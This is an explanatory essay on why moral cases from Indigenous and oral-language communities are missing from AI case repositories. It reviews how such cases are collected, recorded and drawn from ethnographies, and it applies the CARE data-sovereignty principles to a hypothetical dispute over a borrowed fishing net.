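# Moral Cases from Indigenous and Small-Language Communities: Their Absence from AI Case Collections and the Ethics of Collecting Them

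## How moral cases are collected for AI, and who is missing

A moral case describes a particular situation and gives a judgement on what should be done in it, along with any reasons offered for that judgement. People have long reasoned from cases. Common-law courts decide disputes by comparing them with earlier ones, medical and business schools teach from case studies, and between the 14th and 17th centuries theologians and lawyers used cases to reason about moral questions, a practice known as casuistry. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and proposes guiding artificial intelligence (AI) systems with a case repository, a stored collection of cases that serve as precedents when a user asks something new.

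Feng and colleagues collected moral cases for AI from online text, formally qualified experts and crowd workers. These sources include little from communities that reason about right and wrong mainly in speech, or in languages with little written material. Many of these communities, but not all, are Indigenous. People disagree about whether outsiders should collect the missing cases, and on what terms.

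### Cases and principles

The main alternative to a set of cases is a list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, people write a short "constitution", an AI model scores draft answers against it, and developers use the scores to train the system. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which uses legal theory to compare the two approaches, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced their detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than a model trained on human ratings, but detailed principles still gave the researchers finer control. The single principle also left "good for humanity" undefined, so its meaning came from the model's training text. That meaning may lean towards the perspectives the text represents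 best, and peoples who barely appear in the text have almost no influence on it.

Cases give a word like "fair" some content. The model receives a set of decided situations and must find what the fair outcomes have in common, then apply that pattern to the new question. Caputo expects the results to be easier to predict, because the people who built the repository chose the examples and know what is in them. He also grants that the sense of fairness the model acquired from its training text still affects how it interprets the cases. Another advantage of cases is that people who would never agree on a principle, or would each understand it differently, can often agree on what to do about one person in one predicament. Feng and colleagues propose cases as a complement to principles.

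Caputo draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart for an old objection to teaching by example. A father takes off his hat on entering a church and means his son to learn from it, but the son cannot tell from the act alone which features he should copy. Somebody has to say what matters in an example before it can guide anyone. In a case repository this is a separate job, and much depends on who does it.

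### The Washington process, step by step

Feng and colleagues developed their process at the University of Washington with a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, and tested it on legal advice. Their "case" is narrower than a moral case. It is a question that a user might put to an AI system, and the judgement is about which sort of reply the system may properly give, not what the user ought to do. Legal advice is also a separate subject from morality, though a related one. But they describe each step in enough detail to show where people are left out, and a collection of moral cases assembled the same way would leave out the same people.

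The researchers began with 33 seed cases, which are original cases from real sources. Their method is to take these from online communities such as Reddit and Twitter, media outlets, and existing case studies and case law. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people post their legal problems. In one case, the owner of a free mobile game asks what a legal strategy should include. The game has millions of American players, and the owner sells user data and runs advertisements. The researchers lightly edited some posts for clarity and to protect the people who wrote them.

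A problem can enter this set only if it already exists in writing, usually on the web. Case law and published case studies add a few more, but a dispute reaches a law report only if a court heard it, so most disputes that a community settles for itself are left out. The linguist Steven Bird, in *Must NLP be Extractive?* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language), points out that speakers of an oral language ask an elder instead of using the language to look things up. These conversations leave no record for a researcher to find. An alphabet does not necessarily change this. In the Aboriginal community in northern Australia where Bird works, a recently introduced standard spelling made people less willing to write, because they now knew there was a correct way that they had not learned.

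Next the researchers asked experts which facts in a case make a difference. They call these facts key dimensions. In August 2023 they held six workshops over Zoom with 20 legal experts, three or four to a group. The experts were lawyers from various jurisdictions in the United States and the United Kingdom, plus two American law students. Each group looked at seed cases alongside five types of reply that a chatbot might give:

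- a warning that the question breaks content rules
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
- general advice without facts
- a specific answer that cites facts
- a follow-up question

A type of reply counted as appropriate if the expert would not worry about a member of the public receiving it. The experts then explained what had influenced them. For the game company, they named the states where the company operates, the involvement of minors, the kind of data the company collects, the advertisers' own data collection and the wording of the terms of service.

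Lawyers carried out this step, which answers Hart's objection. Feng and colleagues define expertise formally, by factors such as degrees, licences and professional practice. The inclusion of two students suggests that they did not apply the test very strictly, but it was still a test of standing within the legal profession. An elder to whom a whole community brings its quarrels has none of these credentials. Excluding such an elder also affects the later steps, because they can vary only the dimensions identified in this one. Kunwinjku, the language of the community where Bird works, has a rich vocabulary for kinship. The right answer to a dispute may depend on how the two parties are related, but that fact becomes a dimension only if somebody in the workshop thinks to raise it.

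In the third step, the researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to enlarge the collection. They gave it a starting case, one dimension and the number of synthetic cases they wanted. When they asked for three variants of the game company case that differed in the advertisers' data collection, the model wrote one in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they collect it and share it with the company. Feng and colleagues chose this method because writing every variant by hand would take too long, and they considered the task safe for a model because it only changes details within limits people have set.

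If each of the 33 seed cases had five dimensions and each dimension yielded three variants, the repository would gain 495 synthetic cases, all of them still about situations that someone had posted or published. Generating these variants also requires a language that the model can write well. A community whose language the model handles badly would first have to put its cases into English or another language it shares with outsiders.

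In the last step, a crowd worker, someone who does small tasks online, usually for pay, sees a case with the five types of reply. The worker rates each reply on a five-point scale for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers can also edit synthetic cases to remove nonsense or add detail. The cycle repeats until there are enough judgements, but Feng and colleagues had not yet settled how many are enough, and they report no results from this step.

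To take part at this stage, people need an account on a crowd-work platform, an internet connection, some free time and the ability to read the language of the case easily. Bird describes Kabulwarnamyo, a Kunwinjku-speaking settlement of about 50 people that only a light plane can reach for five months of the year. Few crowd workers are likely to live there. Feng and colleagues regard a case as a weak precedent if people take no firm stance on it or if it lacks key details. This could also filter out cases from such communities, because a case that is clear to its own community may look vague to outsiders who don't share the background, and their lack of a firm stance would count against it.

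Reasoning by cases does not itself require any of this. Feng and colleagues present their process as portable between communities, and a community could in principle supply its own seed cases and name its own experts. They note that case law is mainly a Western legal practice, and they ask for future workshops with experts in non-Western legal frameworks. They also plan to add new questions to the repository as users ask them, which would help people who already use AI systems but do little for anyone else. One trial in one field of law is weak evidence about every collection of moral cases, and the conclusion that oral communities are missing is based on where the cases come from, not on a count of them.

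The practical stakes were also small at first. Caputo, writing mostly in spring 2024, reported that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. He has since begun working with the Washington researchers.

### Who is missing

Researchers often describe the missing communities as speakers of low-resource languages, those with little digital text or speech for training AI. The label covers very different situations. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, object to it even for Persian, which has billions of words of digital text but lacks good labelled data for many specialist tasks. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, quotes a colleague's complaint that the same term covers Tamil, with 75 million speakers and texts going back thousands of years, and Cree, an Indigenous language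 of Canada with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. Bird sees writing as the difference between the two languages.

Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, Bird counts about 500 as institutional, meaning they have a standard spelling, schools, widespread literacy and a written literature. The other 6,500 or so are oral languages, which people use for local life and seldom write. Their speakers deal with outsiders in a contact language, usually a regional variety of an institutional language such as English or Spanish. Bird thinks schools and translation can make a local language institutional, and he mentions Zulu and Haitian Creole as languages with institutional support for this.

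Igbo is a large low-resource language. More than 34 million people in south-eastern Nigeria speak it, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a set of recordings for testing speech translation. It has a Latin-based alphabet but not much digital text. A project could collect Igbo moral cases by hiring Igbo writers and asking Igbo-speaking lawyers, and the main remaining obstacles would be lack of money and interest.

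Kunwinjku has about 2,000 speakers, one for every 17,000 speakers of Igbo. (The number is approximate because censuses and surveys have counted speakers of Bininj Kunwok, the wider language that includes Kunwinjku, in different ways, according to AIATSIS, the Australian institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies.) More hiring would not produce as much writing in Kunwinjku as in Igbo, because people do not mainly use Kunwinjku for writing. Elders worry that young people are not learning the full vocabulary. Much of it concerns the natural environment, and people learn it by speaking the language out on the land.

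Another group is Indigenous people who speak mainly a contact language. The word "Indigenous" describes a people and its history, not the language they use at home. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, in *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages spoken* (2025), reports that 76,978 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, or 9.5%, used an Indigenous language at home in 2021. The rest did not report using one. The number of users grew from 49,764 in 2001, but their share fell from 12.1% because the number of people who identify as Indigenous grew faster. More than 150 of the languages remain in use, but only 19 have over 1,000 users.

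Measures of language coverage miss Indigenous people who do not speak a small language. Those who write online mostly write in English, so crawlers collect their words with everyone else's and they are counted as fully served. Language is less of a barrier for them than for a Kunwinjku elder, although Bird notes that language technology still supports local varieties of English poorly. The barrier of credentials is no lower. If a few of them do join a crowd of raters, averaging hides their judgements. Conversely, some speakers of small languages may not be Indigenous in the usual sense, since Bird's local languages include minority languages of Europe.

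### How much of the web is in which language

A language's presence in AI training data is most commonly measured by its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets derive. In the July 2026 crawl, English accounts for 40.58% of pages, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%, according to Mortazavi and colleagues. These shares do not follow the number of speakers. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers, about six times its share of pages, while English has 18.5%, less than half its share. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, puts Tagalog and Khmer, two national languages of Southeast Asia, at about 0.01% each.

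African languages as a group are poorly represented online. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages are African and that together they account for less than 5% of its articles. It puts African languages' share of one large web dataset below 0.5%.

All such percentages depend on how one counts. Common Crawl's figures are shares of pages, which are a poor guide to the number of words. Mortazavi and colleagues also cite a survey that counts websites rather than pages, in which English has a share of about 49.6%. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives English only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, using a method that allows for multilingual sites. The share of English is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

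Oral languages face a worse problem than uncertainty. According to Common Crawl, the software that labels each page's language can recognise 160 languages. More than 6,800 of Bird's 7,000 therefore get no label and cannot appear in Common Crawl's language statistics, however much text exists in them.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set that covers over 1,000 languages and was built with a language identifier that distinguishes 1,880. It explains that if an identifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either removes the text or files it under another language. About 70% of the set's 1,868 combinations of language and script take more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly from Bible sites. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) finds that religious text is also the main source of the data behind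 language identifiers for most low-resource languages, once a system covers more than a few hundred languages.

A community's language can be present in training text while its speakers' own moral judgements are absent. A Bible translation contains many moral cases, but they come from the ancient Near East, and none records what the language's speakers decided about a neighbour or a debt. A developer who checked only whether the language was present would miss this gap. Much of the other training text about such a community is written in a contact language by outsiders such as missionaries, linguists and anthropologists. Some of them acknowledge the limits of their work. Bird quotes a Kunwinjku primer in which the writers tell learners that they are not authorities on all matters Kunwinjku, and that the real experts are the Kunwinjku people. A language model can thus produce fluent English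 about a people without having been trained on judgements that came from them.

### Three views of what to do

Some people want to collect moral cases from these communities so that AI systems can draw on their judgements as well as everyone else's. Others accept collection only under the community's own authority, so that the community decides whether it happens, which cases are included, and what anyone may do with them later. A third group would leave at least some of this reasoning with the people and places that give it meaning, and not turn it into data.

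## The view that the gap should be filled

Supporters of collection start from the fact that AI systems already make decisions about people whose moral cases are in no repository. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that went wrong, both of which affected people whether or not they had ever gone online. A child-protection algorithm in New Zealand referred Māori children to the authorities far more often than the actual number of cases justified. In Australia, an eye-screening tool gave Aboriginal patients many false positives, probably because its developers had trained it only on data from Chinese clinics and the pigmentation of the retina varies between populations.

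Neither system used moral cases, so the examples only partly support the argument. The eye-screening tool made a measurement error that more retinal photographs of Aboriginal patients might correct. The child-protection algorithm is more relevant, because judging whether a child is safe at home usually involves judging how families ought to raise children and which relatives may do it.

Supporters of inclusion can expect chatbots to cause similar trouble. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she must repay a loan that her late brother took from a cousin. If the closest precedents in the repository all come from other communities, the system will apply those communities' standards to her question, probably without telling her. Researchers can question AI models to test how often this would change the answer.

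Legitimacy is another reason to fill the gap, and it would hold even if the new cases changed none of the assistant's answers. An election that bars some voters is unfair even if their votes would not have changed the result. A developer would be claiming too much by saying that a repository serves everyone when it holds nothing from thousands of language communities. The developer could instead say openly that the repository represents some American and British lawyers and a set of crowd workers. That would be more honest, but it would not help the woman with the loan if the developer still offered her the same assistant.

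Vidanaarachchi and colleagues think AI design in general would gain from Indigenous knowledge. They regard mātauranga Māori and Ubuntu as alternative foundations for AI, and object to treating them as something a developer adds at the end. Mātauranga Māori, the Māori body of knowledge, centres on relationships between people, other living beings and the natural world. Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, centres on collective wellbeing.

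Inclusion requires more than adding cases. A developer who adds a few hundred Māori cases to a repository whose key dimensions came from American lawyers is doing roughly what advocates of inclusion object to. They also want communities to help design these systems before deployment, and they want regulators to give legal force to the CARE principles, an Indigenous-led standard for governing data. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument for inclusion and still reject a particular way of getting the cases, whether that is recording new ones, taking them from existing ethnographies, or trying to infer them from values that all societies share.

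### Recording new cases

The most direct way to fill the gap is to ask people. In *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages*, Chidi, Manukuza and colleagues explain how to record speech in African languages for tools such as speech recognition. They draw on work at the universities of Pretoria and Lagos and at groups such as Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds language technology. Africa has over 2,000 languages, and none of them has as much as 5 gigabytes of text in CC100-XL, a dataset of web text in at least 100 languages. A project to collect moral cases would have to do most of the same work, and some more.

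The team begins by finding partners the community trusts. In Nigeria, a project to build a translation system for Tangale, an endangered language, worked with the Tangale Community Development Association. Each speaker gets a consent form in their own language and hears it explained aloud. The team records no names or other identifying details.

It then designs prompts to get people talking freely, narrowing a broad theme to a specific question. In the guide's example, the theme of personal finance narrows to saving and spending, and the speaker sees a picture of a mobile money transaction and hears the question "When has a financial decision you made significantly improved your life?" This question is already close to asking for a moral case. A collector could instead show a picture of a boundary fence and ask about a land quarrel the speaker saw settled.

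Chidi and colleagues advise giving prompts in a shared language, which in Nigeria would be English, to avoid influencing the speaker's choice of words in their own language. That is sensible for vocabulary, but it could backfire with moral questions, because an English prompt about "fairness" or "rights" introduces an English concept before the speaker has said anything. The guide also recommends pictures and silent videos, which would largely avoid this problem.

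The team recruits native speakers of different ages, genders and levels of education, from both towns and villages. This range makes sense for speech recognition, which has to work for everybody's voice. It is less clearly right for moral judgement, where a community may give some people's opinions much more weight than others'. It is also hardly possible in a settlement as small as Kabulwarnamyo.

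After a small pilot, the team records everyone, then cleans up the audio. It re-records slurred or mispronounced words and discards recordings with intrusive background noise or people talking over each other. A recording of a family meeting about a serious dispute would probably not meet these standards. Native speakers transcribe the remaining recordings, a supervisor corrects the transcripts, and a senior linguist gives final approval. People also match each word to its place in the audio by hand, because the software for this does not support even Yoruba or Hausa.

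The labels on each recording include the speaker's gender, age range and dialect. For a moral case, someone who understands the dispute would also have to note who made the judgement and why.

By the guide's estimate, a dataset on the scale of the Tangale one takes 6 to 18 months, although a short collection drive may take only weeks. Costs include annotators, cloud computing and stipends for local researchers. Volunteers can do much of the work, but they need training and a coordinator.

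Progress so far has been uneven. Chidi and colleagues review five well-known datasets for African languages, which together cover just over 30 languages, or roughly 1.5% of all African languages. They also surveyed 90 people who work on African language technology, 41 of them in South Africa. The languages that came up most included isiZulu, Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa, all of which have millions of speakers. The survey was in English, which the team suspects is one reason some people left questions blank. Some respondents described communities that were tired of contributing because they had heard so little back from earlier projects. If moral cases follow the same pattern, Igbo will have a collection long before any language as small as Kunwinjku does.

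However, a useful collection may not need to be large. One of the five projects adapted an existing translation model to African languages using only a few thousand examples per language. New recording is also the only one of these methods that involves living members of the community, and the argument from legitimacy depends on their participation as much as on the cases.

### Cases in existing ethnographies

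Anthropologists have long recorded other peoples' disputes, and using their records would be much cheaper. The best-known collection is in *The Cheyenne Way* (Llewellyn and Hoebel, 1941), a study of law among the Cheyenne of the North American Plains. It contains 53 cases, 20 more than the Washington researchers started with.

Cardesín (2001), in *Enseñando al hombre blanco, abogando por la justicia india* ("Teaching the white man, advocating Indian justice"), recounts how Karl Llewellyn and E. Adamson Hoebel collected Cheyenne cases. Llewellyn was a law professor and a leading American legal realist. The realists held that written rules do not let anyone predict how a court will settle a particular dispute, so a list of Cheyenne rules would have been of little use to him. Hoebel was an anthropologist who had already studied Comanche law. They looked for what they called trouble cases, occasions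 when something had gone wrong, and for each one asked what the trouble was and what people did about it.

Hoebel did the fieldwork in 1935 and 1936 on the Northern Cheyenne reservation at Tongue River, Montana. Llewellyn spent barely ten days there and took charge of the theory. People on the reservation told Hoebel about episodes from roughly 1820 to 1880, the earliest of which happened before any of them were born. The two men dated each episode as closely as they could, and took some other cases from books by George Bird Grinnell, an earlier writer on the Cheyenne. They presented the material using the technique of an American case lawyer, adjusted to suit anthropology. Three of the main chapters deal with killing, with marriage and sex, and with property and inheritance. Horses come up constantly, because people quarrelled over their use and gave them as compensation for a killing or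 a grave insult.

A trouble case includes most of what a moral case needs, but its resolution is what somebody with authority did, which may differ from what people thought was right. The American philosophers Richard Brandt and John Ladd studied ethics more directly, Brandt in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) and Ladd in *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), which is about the Navajo.

Other scholars adopted the trouble-case method, especially in Africa in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Limitations of the Case Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, Gluckman credits Hoebel with making anthropologists record such cases, though the paper is about what the method cannot do.

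One objection is that outsiders chose the cases. Llewellyn was looking for evidence for his theory of law, and he picked the Cheyenne, who numbered about 3,000, because they had a reputation for well-developed ways of settling disputes. He and Hoebel also preferred unusual events, arguing that a crisis reveals more about how a society works than an average day does, and so is typical in a deeper sense. This is a reasonable way to study law, but it is risky for a case repository, because an AI system might treat 53 crises as precedents for ordinary life. Most people keep most of their obligations without dispute, and a collection of disputes leaves that out. Holleman, who did fieldwork in Zululand and among the Shona, sets cases without trouble alongside disputes in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*.

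Cardesín's own objection is that *The Cheyenne Way* mentions battles, treaties and trade with white people throughout, but scarcely considers how they changed Cheyenne law. By the 19th century the Plains peoples were supplying traders with buffalo hides. They needed horses for raids and marriage payments, and wives to prepare the hides, so many of the disputes over horses and elopements arose partly from this trade.

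The people with the power to judge changed too. In 1838 the Dog Soldiers, one of the Cheyenne military societies, became a separate band. They eventually held half the tribe's military strength, took on political functions and clashed with the council of chiefs over making peace. A judgement from 1825 and another from 1865 may come from different authorities, although both would go into a repository under the label "Cheyenne". Cardesín hypothesises that the Bureau of Indian Affairs encouraged the research as part of a debate over a 1934 law on how reservations should govern themselves. He also points out that American anthropologists of the time rarely used historical documents, so the omission was not peculiar to Llewellyn and Hoebel.

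Translation is a further difficulty, since the cases were published in English and in a form that American lawyers would recognise. A developer could use a language model to make hundreds of synthetic cases from them, which would repeat any mistakes in the originals. A Cheyenne user today would then receive advice based on two outsiders' interpretation of her ancestors' disputes.

The Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies from hundreds of societies, would give a developer far more to work with. Anthropologists have indexed it paragraph by paragraph. The subject code for ethics covers breaches such as lying or neglecting kin, as well as conflicts between ideals and practical considerations. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the archive for material on morality in 60 societies, first by the codes for ethics and norms,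 then by keyword. They found 3,460 paragraphs in 603 sources. The average paragraph has about 175 words, long enough to hold a short case.

The archive's sources are also old, and it favours peoples whom outsiders have already studied closely. The sources in the search date from 1704 to 2009, and half appeared in or before 1967. To qualify for the set of 60, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and could work in the local language. These are good standards of evidence, but they exclude any people without that much written about them.

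### Inferring judgements from shared values

If all societies share the same basic values, a developer might not need cases from each of them. The best-known evidence for shared values comes from Curry and colleagues, who were testing a theory of morality and do not discuss AI. The theory, which they call morality-as-cooperation, holds that moral rules solve problems that arise whenever people try to cooperate. They use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, to identify seven types of cooperative behaviour. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as good.

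Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. They found 962 judgements in 761 paragraphs, and 961 of these were positive.

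| Behaviour | Societies with a positive judgement (of 60) | Positive judgements | Negative judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 |

The one negative judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admire open stealing because it shows that the thief is not afraid of his victims. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approve of respect for property.

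This is good evidence against the idea that some societies despise loyalty to kin or admire cowardice, but weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values. The coders found an average of 4.4 per society, with all seven among the Hokkien of Taiwan and only one among the Somali. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this variation to gaps in the ethnographies, and they did find more values in societies described in more paragraphs. Even a passing mention of "family loyalty" was enough to count as a positive judgement.

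A coding scheme of this kind captures only what its categories cover. The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for sharing and condemnation of stinginess, but the researchers left most of it out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with kin, friends or anyone at all. They counted sharing only if it settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder had counted sharing in general, and agreement on that item was 0.14. An AI system built on the seven values would therefore offer little guidance on generosity, which many of these societies evidently cared about. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom adds that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he doubts that these are all about cooperation. The researchers reply that their theory may yet explain sexual morality but agree that this remains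 to be seen.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They replaced the human coders with software that counts words from a dictionary of terms for the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people make their living. Their results matched the earlier coding by hand. But both studies rely on the Human Relations Area Files, so the larger one cannot correct a bias the ethnographers shared. Counting words also cannot show how anyone settled a dispute.

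Most moral cases involve conflicts between values, and the studies offer little help with these. Curry and colleagues could record whether a value was present in a society, but not how strongly people held it or what they did when it conflicted with another. Apart from the Chuuk example, they found only 18 conflicts between the seven values, half of them between family and group. The ethnographers described these as conflicts without treating one value as good and the other as bad. The researchers had the impression that societies differed in whether they put family or group first, and in whether they preferred revenge or keeping the peace.

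The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the study, shows that people within a single tradition can disagree. Confucius and Xunzi, a later Confucian, both thought that sons owed their fathers a great deal. But Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with following his father.

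People who share a value can still reach opposite judgements. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. An AI system could not work out how to divide the money just from knowing that both players valued fairness.

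Curry and colleagues offer a possible answer in their theory, which predicts that a society will prioritize the kinds of cooperation that matter most in its circumstances. They suggest testing this against factors such as family size, reliance on trade and how often people move. If the prediction is accurate, a developer could estimate a community's priorities from facts about how it lives. Wong doubts that the idea of cooperation is precise enough to show which form best suits given conditions. Even if the prediction is accurate, a developer would learn only general priorities, such as that family comes before group.

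Many cases depend on finer distinctions. A man who can pay school fees for only one child may have to choose between his own son and his sister's son. Curry and colleagues would count either choice as helping kin. Their coding guide lists leaving property to one's offspring as an example, yet in some matrilineal societies a man's property goes to his sister's children. Two neighbouring communities could agree that a man should help his kin but disagree about which boy's fees he should pay.

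## The view that the community must hold authority: the CARE principles and Indigenous data sovereignty

To learn which boy's fees a man should pay, a developer would have to ask people in each community. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty don't object to the question itself, but to outsiders deciding what to ask, keeping the answers and choosing what happens to them. *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Leonard, Russo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition: the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and application of data about their communities, peoples, lands and resources. On this view, the community decides whether to contribute to a repository and on what terms, and a gap in the repository does not entitle anyone to fill it.

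### Why Indigenous peoples claimed authority over data

Much of the argument comes from bad experiences with researchers. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, quotes a 1996 royal commission report, which found that nobody had consulted Aboriginal people about what information to collect, who should gather and keep it, or who could see it. First Nations, one of Canada's three Indigenous groups alongside Inuit and Métis, complained that outsiders did too much research on them and did not bring back the results. The Centre also cites a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai people of Arizona, in which researchers later used people's blood samples to study other topics without asking them.

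According to the Centre, no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its own information. A privacy law may let a person remove their name from a database, but it gives their community no say over a description of how its members share food.

The open-data movement then made the problem larger. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) explains that research data used to belong to the researcher, and that many funders now require publicly funded projects to share it. For an Indigenous community, this meant that data one outsider had controlled became available to all outsiders. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most of this data. Leonard and colleagues describe genetic data collected under strict ethical protocols that no longer applied once someone uploaded the data to a large database.

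Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include information about land and the environment, about individuals, and about peoples as collectives, which covers oral histories and stories. The definition applies no matter who collected the information. A moral case that an elder tells today is therefore Indigenous data, and so are the Cheyenne cases that Llewellyn and Hoebel collected.

### FAIR and CARE

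Scientists who favour data sharing often follow the 2016 FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data lose much of their value if nobody can find them or combine them with other data after a project ends, and the principles address this problem. A FAIR case repository would give each case a permanent identifier, a description, a standard format and clear conditions of use. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that FAIR data need not be open to everyone, so long as the conditions for access are clear.

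A collection of cases taken without permission could still meet all four FAIR principles. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises FAIR for focusing on features of data that make sharing easier while ignoring history and differences in power.

Indigenous and allied academics and practitioners drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018. The organisers had compared Indigenous and mainstream frameworks for governing data. Participants thought the mainstream frameworks dealt well enough with the data themselves, so they concentrated on people and purpose, which the Indigenous frameworks emphasised. They settled on four principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles.

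CARE conflicts more directly with the rule that data should be "open by default", one of the principles of the Open Data Charter, an international initiative to open up government data. Carroll and colleagues compared the Charter with FAIR and CARE and found that it reflected all four FAIR principles but directly addressed only one CARE principle, collective benefit. They would keep the presumption of openness for other data but let Indigenous peoples help decide how it applies to theirs.

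### The four principles applied to one case

Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* reproduces the principles in full, with three sub-principles under each. The wording has to cover every kind of data, from census returns to genetic samples, so applying it to a moral case takes some interpretation.

Suppose a fisherman makes a large catch with a net he borrowed from his cousin. He gives the best fish to his wife's parents and sends the cousin a few small ones late in the day. The cousin complains in front of everybody. Years later, an elder tells the story and explains how the family settled it. The fisherman should have let his cousin choose first, because it was the cousin's net, but the cousin should have gone to their aunt instead of shaming him in public. A company building a case repository hears about the story and wants to record it.

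Under the principle of collective benefit, the community must be able to benefit from the data. Before recording anything, the company would need to find out what people there would count as a benefit. They might value a set of recordings for the school more than an AI assistant that knows about borrowed nets. One sub-principle requires institutions to support the community's own use of the data, so the company should record the story in a form people can use and give them a copy. Another concerns government. If officials treated gifts of fish to relatives as illegal sales, the community could use the case to explain what its members were doing. The third is that the community should get a fair share of any value the data create, which becomes important once the company sells its assistant. Paying the elder for an afternoon's work would not be enough on its own, and neither would arguing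 that better AI benefits everyone.

Authority to control has the largest consequences for a case repository. Indigenous peoples have both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, which means that they agree without pressure, before collection begins and knowing the full plans. The elder can agree to tell the story, but the people must also agree through their own institutions, and they have a right to help write the rules for collecting it. Working out who can give that agreement is difficult.

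During collection, the community decides how it is represented and identified in the case. Lawyers named the facts that made a difference in the Washington process, but here people who understand the quarrel would say whether it matters more that the fisherman borrowed the net or that he borrowed it from a relative. They would also decide whether the record should name their community. Afterwards, the company must give the community access to the data and let it lead decisions about who else gets access. The community might let the local school and clinic use the case but turn down a company in another country.

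This principle rules out many of the ways developers gather text. Scraping a website involves no consent, and a tick-box on a recording app obtains consent from one person at most. An open licence lets anyone reuse the case, so the community can no longer choose who does. A developer also could not take the story from an old ethnography, even if the copyright had expired.

Responsibility includes a duty to publish evidence of how the data are used and how the community has benefited. The company could do this fairly easily if its assistant looked up precedents whenever it answered a question, because the company could then log each use of the fishing case. If it trained a model on the case instead, it might not be able to tell which answers the case had influenced.

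The sub-principles on responsibility call for relationships that the community regards as respectful, for help with data skills and equipment, and for money to produce data in Indigenous languages. The company might start by training local people to record and transcribe. The elder would then tell the story in the local language, using its kinship terms. Many languages have different words for a mother's brother's son and a father's brother's son, while English calls both "cousin", and the judgement might depend on which of these the owner of the net was.

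The company is also responsible for interpreting the case in a way that respects people's dignity. If a language model wrote 50 variants in which the net became a boat or the cousin became a neighbour, the company would probably need somebody from the community to check them. Sending a recording team for two days and having crowd workers thousands of miles away label the results would not be enough.

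The ethics principle makes Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing the primary concern at every stage. The community assesses benefits and harms by its own values, so approval from a university ethics committee is not enough. Community members might warn the company that the cousin's grandchildren still live nearby, or that a fisheries department could quote the story as proof that families cannot manage their own fishing ground. Under the principle, data should also not portray a people in terms of deficit. A repository containing only quarrels might do that, though a single quarrel about fish probably would not. Another sub-principle requires the company to address imbalances of power and resources, so if it brought a lawyer to the negotiations, it might have to pay for the community's lawyer too.

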